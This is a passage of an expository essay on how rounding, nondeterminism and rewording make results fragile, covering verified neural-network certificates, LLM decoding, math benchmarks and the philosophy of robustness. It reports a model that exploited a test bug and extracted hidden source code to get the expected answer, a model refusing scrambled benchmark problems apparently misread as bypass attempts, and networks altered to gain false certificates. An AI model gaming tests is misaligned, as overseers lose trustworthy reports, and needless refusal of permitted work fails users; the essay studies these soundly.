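Murray's experiments suggest that this should not much worry someone whose network has no hidden switch, at least for the Lipschitz method. He tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and whose correctness has a machine-checked proof. Counterexamples existed for all three image networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found none for any certified test image. The search could have missed some, but most images passed the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

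Murray then altered the MNIST network in a way that made no difference to the certifier's exact calculations but greatly magnified the rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. A laboratory that trained its own network is unlikely to encounter this problem by accident, but a regulator who certifies other people's networks has to consider that a supplier may want to cheat.

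False certificates may also be hard to notice. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the standard benchmarks for verifiers lack known right answers. If one verifier certifies an image and no other can find a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the certificate is sound.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

A safety margin for rounding error has to be calculated from how much rounding can change the particular network's output. Jia and Rinard reject arbitrary margins, such as proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such margins are large enough, and a network's designer can make the rounding errors as large as he likes.

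Murray's certifier does such a calculation. It cannot simply use a larger Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Instead, let E be a limit on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E′ a limit that holds for every image within ε of x. Then

computed margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E′

exact margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x − Lε

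exact margin at x ≥ computed margin at x − E

Putting these together, the label is safe if

computed margin at x > Lε + E + E′

Suppose the computed margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, so Lε is 1.5. If E and E′ are each 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.7 and the certificate holds. If they are each 0.3, the right-hand side is 2.1 and the program cannot certify the image, although the image passed the old check.

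The certifier finds E and E′ by working through the network one layer at a time. If Dₖ is the limit on the error after layer k, then

Dₖ = αₖ Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ

Here αₖ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an incoming error, and βₖ is the new rounding error it adds. The input is exact, so D₀ is zero. In a ten-layer network where α is always 2 and β is always one millionth, the limit after the last layer is about a thousandth, or about a hundred times the sum of the new errors. Real errors are usually much smaller, because they partly cancel and rarely reach the worst case in every layer. Before deployment, a developer can therefore also run the network in double precision, measure how far the 32-bit values differ, and use the difference to get a tighter limit that is still safe.

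The table shows the verified accuracy of four of Murray's six networks, before and after allowing for 32-bit rounding. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

| Test images | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case limit | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
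| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The drop for CIFAR-10 means that the program can no longer rule out that rounding makes the photograph unsafe for about half of the certified photographs, though they may still be safe. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius to be certified, compared with 35 times for a version of EMNIST. This makes the rounding limit much larger relative to Lε for CIFAR-10. The size of the network does not explain the drop, since a network of the same design lost only about one percentage point on that version of EMNIST.

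Other verifiers can lose far more verified accuracy when they account for rounding. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, which tracks the range of every neuron. GPUPoly's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, even though the comparison did not count all the rounding it should have. GPUPoly measures perturbations differently, so the two programs' absolute scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference between their losses is very large.

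Such a guarantee holds only if the deployed program follows the rules the proof assumes. Murray's theory assumes standard rounding to the nearest representable number, and the certifier checks that no value becomes too large to store. The limit holds for any order of addition within a weighted sum, so changing the number of processor cores does not break it. But the theory covers only networks whose layers are plain weighted sums followed by functions the computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid add rounding of their own. Some software also replaces very small numbers with zero, which requires a slightly different analysis. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program that could contain a bug.

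Jia and Rinard recommend that every verifier state which implementations its results apply to. This is difficult because the usual file formats for exchanging networks leave out implementation details. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the alternative of writing the network as a program, usually in C, and verifying that program. The proof then applies to the actual sequence of operations, but the available tools can handle only small networks and often fail to reach an answer.

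Another way to deal with rounding errors is to restrict all the weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps. The program can then remove any small error by rounding each result to the nearest allowed multiple, so every implementation gives the same answer. Jia and Rinard pointed out that researchers knew much less about training and verifying such networks than about ordinary ones.

Without this kind of design, lower precision makes the problem worse. In Murray's tests, allowing for rounding made no difference to the results at 64 bits, but at 16 bits neither his certifier nor GPUPoly could certify any image. If a developer proves a network robust at 32 bits and then switches to 16 to save time or memory, the proof no longer applies.

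## Numerical noise and rewording in language-model reasoning

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, so their answers vary. If the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score. Researchers often use this method, called greedy decoding, to make a test repeatable because it involves no random choice, but the same question can still get different answers.

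### How rounding changes a word

Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change a score in that range by up to 0.031. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the same 0.0625 step in a small model's scores.

Suppose a model is partway through a calculation, and its two leading candidates for the next token are "add" and "subtract". Their exact scores differ by 0.01. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the rounding errors differ:

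| | "add" | "subtract" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 12.53 | 12.52 |
| Request alone, before the last rounding | 12.54 | 12.52 |
| Request alone, in BF16 | 12.5625 | 12.5 |
| In a batch, before the last rounding | 12.52 | 12.54 |
| In a batch, in BF16 | 12.5 | 12.5625 |

The model picks "add" when the request runs alone and "subtract" when it runs in a batch. It calculates every later token from text that contains the chosen word, so the two answers can become quite different. The rounding error only has to change one word choice to have this effect, whereas in a weather model it grows gradually.

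*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs on the same question in which the top two candidates for the next token changed order. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The difference between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. That difference is 0.125 in the first run, exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, and almost zero in the second. A change of one rounding step could therefore account for the new order.

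Thinking Machines gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference introduced no error.

Near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many steps at which one can occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a model with half a billion parameters through 32,640 steps, first with each input alone and then with inputs in batches of 32. In BF16, the leading token changed at 320 steps. In FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than BF16, it changed at 45, and in 32-bit single precision it never changed. In another FP16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, although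 only 4.3 per cent of steps were that close.

They also tested a version of the model trained on school mathematics, and counted 197 flips in about 30,000 steps, a rate of 0.65 per cent. Its answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips are independent, the probability that an answer contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.54

In the measurements, 53.8 per cent of the answers differed, close to the simple calculation's estimate. At the same rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost always differ somewhere.

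A model's final answer can stay the same even when its wording changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes answers that match bit for bit from answers that mean the same thing, and cites studies in which the final answer varied much less than the wording. A model can also recover from a bad step. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment that put an arithmetic error into a model's written working and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by 7 per cent for GPT 5.2 and 3 per cent for Qwen3 235B, but by 56 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 58 per cent for Ministral 3B, which are much smaller. The smaller models depend heavily on each earlier step being right, while the larger ones often seem to notice the error or work around it.

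### What this does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much numerical noise affects accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, and the last column is the average standard deviation in answer length.

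| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, 32-bit | Length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are the reasoning models, and their longer answers give a flip more chances to occur and more text to affect. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points, two runs of the same model on different set-ups would typically differ by about 13 points. A researcher comparing two models with one run each could easily mistake that difference for progress.

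The small size of the test exaggerates the effect, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90 per cent of its responses differed somewhere between set-ups. Many of those differences evidently did not change whether the final answer was correct. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for the much larger models that most people use.

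With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2 per cent of the first model's MATH500 answers differed, but memory use and running time double. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers differed.

They partly attribute the noise to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this explanation, because the calculations that produce a language model's answer rarely depend on which processor core finishes first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment supports Thinking Machines, since running each text alone twice produced no flips. Yuan and colleagues' results also fit this account, because their experiments changed the batch size and the hardware, not just the timing.

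### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines wrote kernels (routines that run on a graphics card) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case was attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep the card busy, but use a different number of groups when the card has more requests to process. The new kernel fixes the group size at 256, leaving 232 tokens in the last group, so the partial sums don't depend on the other requests.

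With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the new kernels, so they could become faster still. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the same approach.

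*LLM-42* (2026) points out that all requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one user's need for repeatable answers slows down everyone in the batch, including users who don't benefit. A server can instead calculate quickly and recheck only the risky steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe one such method, MarginGate, which rechecks a step when its top two scores are close. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it rechecked about 19 per cent of steps.

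According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the kernels' results still depend on the type of graphics card, and matching results across types requires further restrictions on the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduler and its store of earlier calculations have to behave consistently, because a kernel can't compensate for differences in the input they give it.

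Testing a system on texts of only one length can make it seem repeatable when it isn't. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 512 tokens gave identical scores at every batch size. At 384 tokens, the scores were identical in batches of 32, but more than half of the steps changed in batches of 8 or 16.

Even a perfect version of this repair makes answers repeatable without making them stable. If "add" and "subtract" have almost equal scores, a model running on fixed kernels will produce the same word every time for the same prompt. An extra comma in the prompt changes the scores slightly and may change the word. Like freezing the operating system under FreeSurfer, the repair also hides a useful warning. Before the repair, 80 different answers showed that some of the model's choices were close. Afterwards, a user sees only one answer and cannot tell which choices were close.

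Stability requires wider margins between a model's two leading scores, so Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised a small model during training whenever those scores were too close. Flips fell from 197 to 128, and the proportion of answers that differed fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. But the model's accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent, and the benefit did not carry over to other kinds of text.

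### Changing the question

Rewording a question disturbs a model far more than a rounding error does, because it changes the input to every calculation from the start. The best-known test of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, is in *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

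Across sets of 100 questions, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. We can therefore infer little from the observed gaps except that the models were sometimes wrong.

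The change in the average score is better evidence. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the upper end of their range on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, however, the average drop was negligible.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such additions reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65 per cent, and o1-preview's accuracy also fell significantly.

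Later studies found similar weaknesses, mainly in smaller models:

- *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. Those that contained numbers reduced accuracy by up to 51.55 per cent. Sentences without numbers did little harm at first, but performance eventually collapsed as more were added.
- *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distracting details reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set of problems. Reasoning models did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary models.
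- *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made smaller changes, such as replacing a name or writing a number in another format. Three widely used models changed their answers on 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of problems.

The last result measures how many answers changed, not how much accuracy fell. If 25 answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and 15 go from wrong to right, 40 have changed but accuracy has fallen by only 10 percentage points. The changes are still worrying for anyone who needs the answer to one particular question.

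Some larger models, however, lose little accuracy when the text of a problem is altered. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in thirteen ways without changing the mathematics. They inserted "not not" before words, reversed the letters of each word, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Except in the "not not" version, the prompt explained how to recover the original. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Among models with public weights, Nemotron-7B lost 53 per cent and Qwen3-30B lost 47 per cent.

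Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

These are the most recent large models in any of these studies, though OpenAI has since followed GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The old figure of 65 per cent should not be used to describe current models. But GPT-5.4's figure of 3 per cent comes from scrambled text, so it doesn't measure how often the five small kiwis would mislead the model.

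### Why accuracy falls

One possible explanation is that models have memorised the published problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites evidence, from tests designed to control for this, that memorisation accounts for part of the loss. An experiment in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* also suggests memorisation. When the question was deleted from each problem, OpenAI's o3 still gave the expected answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the question was included.

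This might be memory or good guessing. Most people who heard only the description of Oliver's three days of picking would guess that the question was how many kiwis he had. The experiment would be more convincing if it used problems that no model could have seen.

Memorised answers also can't explain most of the accuracy lost to irrelevant sentences. Mirzadeh and colleagues added these sentences to problems whose numbers they had already changed, so a remembered answer wouldn't have helped even without them. They suggest instead that models imitate the solution steps in their training data, where a problem usually contains only the information it needs. A model that has learned from such problems to use every number will also use irrelevant ones, as when it subtracts the five kiwis.

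Some direct evidence suggests that irrelevant text distracts models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small reasoning model attended much more to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response, and every open-weight model became less accurate on the last one. Neither finding proves that attention caused the errors, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may attend to the wrong text as a result. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered questions also led to worse written reasoning, and that better written reasoning was associated with more correct answers. This suggests that the alterations affect the reasoning and not just the final answer.

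Sometimes the new question is harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened a problem about the price of a phone call by adding another price band, and then a discount for bills over $10. Accuracy fell faster with each addition, which they took as a sign that the models were not reasoning formally. But a conditional discount may be harder than another price band, and people would make more mistakes on the longer question too. Golikov and colleagues raise a similar objection to changing the numbers, because a wrong answer may come from bad arithmetic rather than bad reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this by keeping the new numbers close to the original range and checking that the models could handle the arithmetic.

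The objection also applies to Golikov and colleagues' own test. Undoing their changes is extra work, although they say the difficulty stays the same because a person with pen and paper could do it. The test is therefore closer to giving the model a second task than to rewording the first. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference probably comes from reading the grid. Answers that reached the length limit also counted as wrong, which penalised models that used up their tokens on decoding.

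Finally, the altered questions may be faulty. A reader might think, with some strain, that the small kiwis were mentioned because Oliver doesn't want to count them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out such misunderstandings by first showing the models eight solved examples in which the extra information had to be ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The researchers also checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. A few faulty questions could still explain a 3 per cent loss, but they couldn't explain a 50 per cent loss.

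No single explanation covers all these results. Memorisation fits the losses from changed numbers, but distraction is a much better explanation for the losses from irrelevant sentences. Added difficulty seems to cause much of the loss from scrambled text. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were incapable of genuine logical reasoning, which goes further than their evidence. GPT-5.4's small losses also make it hard to extend that conclusion to language models in general.

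### Voting over many answers

If a rounding error can change a single answer, an obvious remedy is to ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero. A researcher can then average the scores to measure a model's accuracy more precisely, or a user can take the most common answer.

Averaging accuracy over repeated attempts at each problem reduces its variation across set-ups. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME 2024, using six set-ups. The standard deviation of its average accuracy across set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64. Six set-ups are too few for a precise estimate, and at 64 attempts the 32-bit version varied more than the BF16 one. Still, both BF16 figures are far below the 9.15 points for single greedy answers.

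Taking a majority vote over several attempts can make a model's answer more accurate. If the attempts are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of 15 is right 95 per cent of the time. An occasional flipped word rarely changes the result, because it would have to change several votes.

But if the model makes the same mistake 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right only 5 per cent of the time. More votes make this worse, because voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. The near-unanimous result may also look more trustworthy than a single attempt.

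Voting therefore works best when the wrong answers differ. If a model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the mistakes are scattered over twenty different numbers. The kiwi problem is unfavourable because the natural mistake always gives 185. Adding another model might not help, as o1-mini and Llama3-8B made the same mistake. Rewording the question between attempts could remove errors that depend on a particular phrase, but every faithful rewording would still mention the five small kiwis.

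### When the scoring rule decides the number

A published number about AI can also depend heavily on a choice unrelated to noise. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

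| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The difference comes from how cheating is scored, not from noise. Running the model again, using more precise arithmetic or averaging more attempts would not tell METR which scoring rule to use, because each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the task's rules, while counting it as success also credits the ability to get round them. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

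METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty about which scoring rule is appropriate, so quoting "11.3 hours" with its interval would still leave out the most important qualification. METR also believes that the exact instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a small change to the prompt could change the number of cheating runs, and how much the published figure changed would depend on the scoring rule.

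## Whether fragile results should be distrusted

Suppose a program reports that a patient's hippocampus measures 4.2837 cubic centimetres, and an operating-system update changes the figure by 3 per cent. Many people would conclude that they can't trust the program. Their argument has three premises:

1. Perturbations of a certain size occur when people use the program.
2. Perturbations of that size change the result.
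3. A result that changes for reasons irrelevant to the question does not support the precise claim.

Therefore, nobody should trust the claim at its stated precision.

Even if this argument is right, the measurement may still be useful. Three per cent of 4.2837 is about 0.13, so the last three digits mean nothing, but the scan could be good evidence that the volume is roughly 4.3. If a doctor only needs to know whether the volume is above 3, the update makes no difference.

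For the hippocampus, the update is both the perturbation that occurs in use and the one that changes the result. In other cases, the argument can fail because its first two premises are only about the size of a perturbation. Random noise of a given size may occur every day, and a carefully chosen perturbation of the same size may change the result, yet the result may never change in practice.

### When a worst case matters

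The linear image classifier described earlier can mislabel an image with a score of 1 if every pixel changes by one brightness step in a direction chosen to mislead it. Random changes of the same size would do this only if they shifted the score by 114 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice.

A worst case still matters if someone gains from a wrong answer, because an attacker will look for the perturbation that causes it. The rarity of that perturbation under random noise gives no protection, but a certified radius protects against perturbations within that radius.

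How often people use a program can also matter. Gaussian noise exceeds six standard deviations about once in a billion draws. A hospital that processes 10,000 scans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing such an error, while a service that answers a billion requests a year should expect one a year. But even in a billion uses, the noise would not get anywhere near 114 standard deviations.

Selecting extreme outputs can make rare errors common among those selected. Suppose a program scores a million molecules as possible drugs and keeps the best. If all of them are useless, with a true score of 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the top score will average about 4.9. Scoring that molecule again with fresh noise would expose the mistake. The danger is greater if the program can also alter the molecules to raise their scores, because it then searches much as an attacker would.

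In many medical uses, nobody is trying to mislead the program, the hospital acts on ordinary results as well as extreme ones, and the number of scans is moderate. The useful figure is then how often real disturbances change the answer. The searches by Antun and colleagues and by Genzel and colleagues were not designed to measure that. Adding random noise to the pixels is not enough either, because a new scanner can shift many pixels in the same direction.

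### Changes a method should ignore

A program that detects tumours has to respond to small changes in an image, because an early tumour makes only a small change. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel has a Euclidean length of about 16, while a lesion that brightens a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by 1 has a length of only 5. A program that ignored every change smaller than the noise would miss the lesion.

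A method should ignore a change to its input if the true answer to the question stays the same, whatever the size of the change. For example, 3,599 is 59 × 61, but changing its last digit to 3 gives 3,593, which is prime. A program that tests for primes should change its answer, while one that rounds to the nearest thousand should return 4,000 for both.

The same change in an image can also have different causes. A photograph of a skin mark may be redder because the clinic changed its lamp or because the skin is inflamed, and the pixels may be identical in both cases. No program could then tell the two causes apart from the photograph alone, so the clinic has to control the lighting or record it.

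Deciding which changes in its input a program should ignore takes several people. The doctor who will act on the answer has to state the question, a dermatologist knows which changes in the skin affect the diagnosis, and an engineer can measure how much the cameras vary. They should agree on the list before testing the program, because otherwise its developer can dismiss every perturbation that causes a failure as unrealistic.

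Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, defends a general version of the third premise, which he traces to Duhem. According to this principle, we are justified in inferring from a model that the world has a property only if all sufficiently similar models have that property too. His argument starts from the imprecision of measurement. If several similar models represent the phenomenon equally well but only some have the property, we have no grounds for relying on one rather than another to decide whether the world has it.

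What counts as "sufficiently similar" depends on what the instruments can distinguish, what else we know, and what we want to find out. For example, two falling objects whose starting speeds differ by a millimetre per second will be 3.6 metres apart after an hour. A precise enough measurement of the speed keeps the error in the predicted position small for any fixed period, but no measurement keeps it small indefinitely. We can therefore justify a prediction for the next hour even when we cannot justify one for the whole future.

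Assumptions can also make an unstable result stable. Geophysicists estimate the density of the Earth's interior from earthquake waves, but very different densities may fit almost the same measurements. Fletcher explains that they get a stable answer by excluding densities that vary implausibly over short distances. This is reasonable if the excluded densities are implausible, but the stable answer will be wrong if one of them is correct.

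Taken strictly, the principle sets a worst-case standard, since a single similar model without the property blocks the inference. Fletcher leaves open whether to allow improbable exceptions, and suggests that the answer may depend on how much risk the user will accept. We should surely allow some, because otherwise we could never rely on a label that only a 114-standard-deviation draw of random noise would change.

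### How much evidence survives the noise

The third premise is also too strong, because support comes in degrees. A result that sometimes changes for irrelevant reasons can still be evidence, though weaker than it appears.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. For a positive medical test, it is the probability of a positive result in a sick person divided by the probability of one in a healthy person. Suppose a test correctly identifies 95 per cent of sick people (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

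Now suppose that noise flips 10 per cent of the outputs at random. A sick person gets a positive result if the test is right and noise leaves the answer alone, or if the test is wrong and noise flips it:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

For a healthy person, the probability of a positive result is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1. We multiply the odds of disease before the test by this ratio to get the odds after a positive result. If 10 per cent of the people tested are sick, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A positive result from the noiseless test raises them to 19 to 9, a probability of 68 per cent. With the noise, the probability is 41 per cent.

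| Outputs flipped | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disease after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 68% |
| 1% | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 6.1 | 41% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |

Noise weakens the most accurate tests the most. If noise flipped 10 per cent of the results of an otherwise perfect test, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 10 per cent of the people tested had the disease, a patient who tested positive would still have a 50 per cent chance of being healthy.

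The calculation assumes that the developers measured the 95 per cent figures without the noise. If they tested the program under ordinary working conditions, the figures already include the effect of the noise, and correcting for it would count it twice.

The calculation also assumes that every patient's result is equally likely to flip, which is often false. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients, sick and healthy alike, are so close to the threshold that their results are coin tosses, while noise never affects anyone else. The average flip rate is still 10 per cent and the average probability of disease after a positive result still 41 per cent. But the probability is 68 per cent for a patient far from the threshold. For a patient close to the threshold, it stays at 10 per cent because the test provides no information.

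Repeated runs with fresh noise can help distinguish these patients, whereas a single run gives both an equally definite result. Five such runs always agree for a patient far from the threshold, but they agree only one time in sixteen for a patient whose results are coin tosses.

### Stable and wrong

A stable result can still be wrong, like that of the program that always prints 7, so the argument does not work in reverse. For a more realistic case, suppose a program always counts a strip of neighbouring tissue as part of the hippocampus, which adds 0.5 cubic centimetres to every volume. Doctors order further tests when the measured volume is below 4. A patient whose true volume is 3.7 gets a result of 4.2 every time, on every computer, and never gets those tests. A second program is less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it has no bias and would miss this patient only about once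 in 700 scans.

Passing a stability test is weak evidence of correctness. Suppose that 95 per cent of sound programs pass such a test, but so do 60 per cent of faulty ones. A sound program is then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (0.95/0.6), so a pass hardly changes our opinion of the program. A faulty program is 8 times as likely to fail as a sound one (0.4/0.05). These figures are invented, but a failure will generally be stronger evidence than a pass as long as many faults have nothing to do with noise.

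### Agreement across methods

One way to look for bias is to try a different method. The population biologist Richard Levins defended a version of this idea in 1966, when he advised studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Harris, in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, calls this phrase a shibboleth among supporters of the approach.

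Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discusses the broader practice of studying something by several different means, which he calls triangulation and traces back to Aristotle. He opens by quoting the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted philosophical reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres instead of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Adams's uncertainty sum gives a similar reason to worry about chains of reasoning, since every extra premise can add uncertainty. Using many lines of argument avoids this problem only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

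If two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 19 and make independent errors, two positive results have a combined ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. They raise a patient's chance of disease from 10 per cent to 98 per cent. But suppose the tests share a flaw that makes both of them positive in 4 per cent of healthy people, which accounts for most of each test's 5 per cent false-positive rate. Even if their other errors are independent, the combined ratio is only about 22.5, and the chance of disease is 71 per cent, barely more than the 68 per cent from one test. Adding more tests with the same flaw cannot raise the ratio above 1/0.04 = 25.

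*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) challenged Levins's method and, according to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010), concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". The calculation above shows why a definition matters. Agreement between models can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether the models share an error, and counting them does not tell us which.

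Replying to Orzack and Sober in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, Plutynski defends the method as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". This seems right only for the assumptions that differ between the models. If a result survives when we replace one simplification with another, we have some reason to think it doesn't depend on either, but we learn nothing about whether it depends on an assumption that every model makes.

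Philosophers still disagree about how to measure the variety of evidence. Harris (2025) writes in *Robustness Reexamined* that Bayesian accounts typically appeal to probabilistic independence, as in the calculation with two tests. She examines the limits of a newer account by Jonah Schupbach, which treats robustness analysis as a form of explanatory reasoning.

It helps to ask how each method could go wrong. Since FastSurfer was trained on FreeSurfer's segmentations, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. An expert's hand-drawn outline of the hippocampus would be a better check, and a measurement of the tissue itself would be better still. If a neural network and a conventional method reconstruct the same accelerated scan and agree about a detail in the kernel, their agreement may come from a shared assumption about what brains look like.

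### Errors in the model itself

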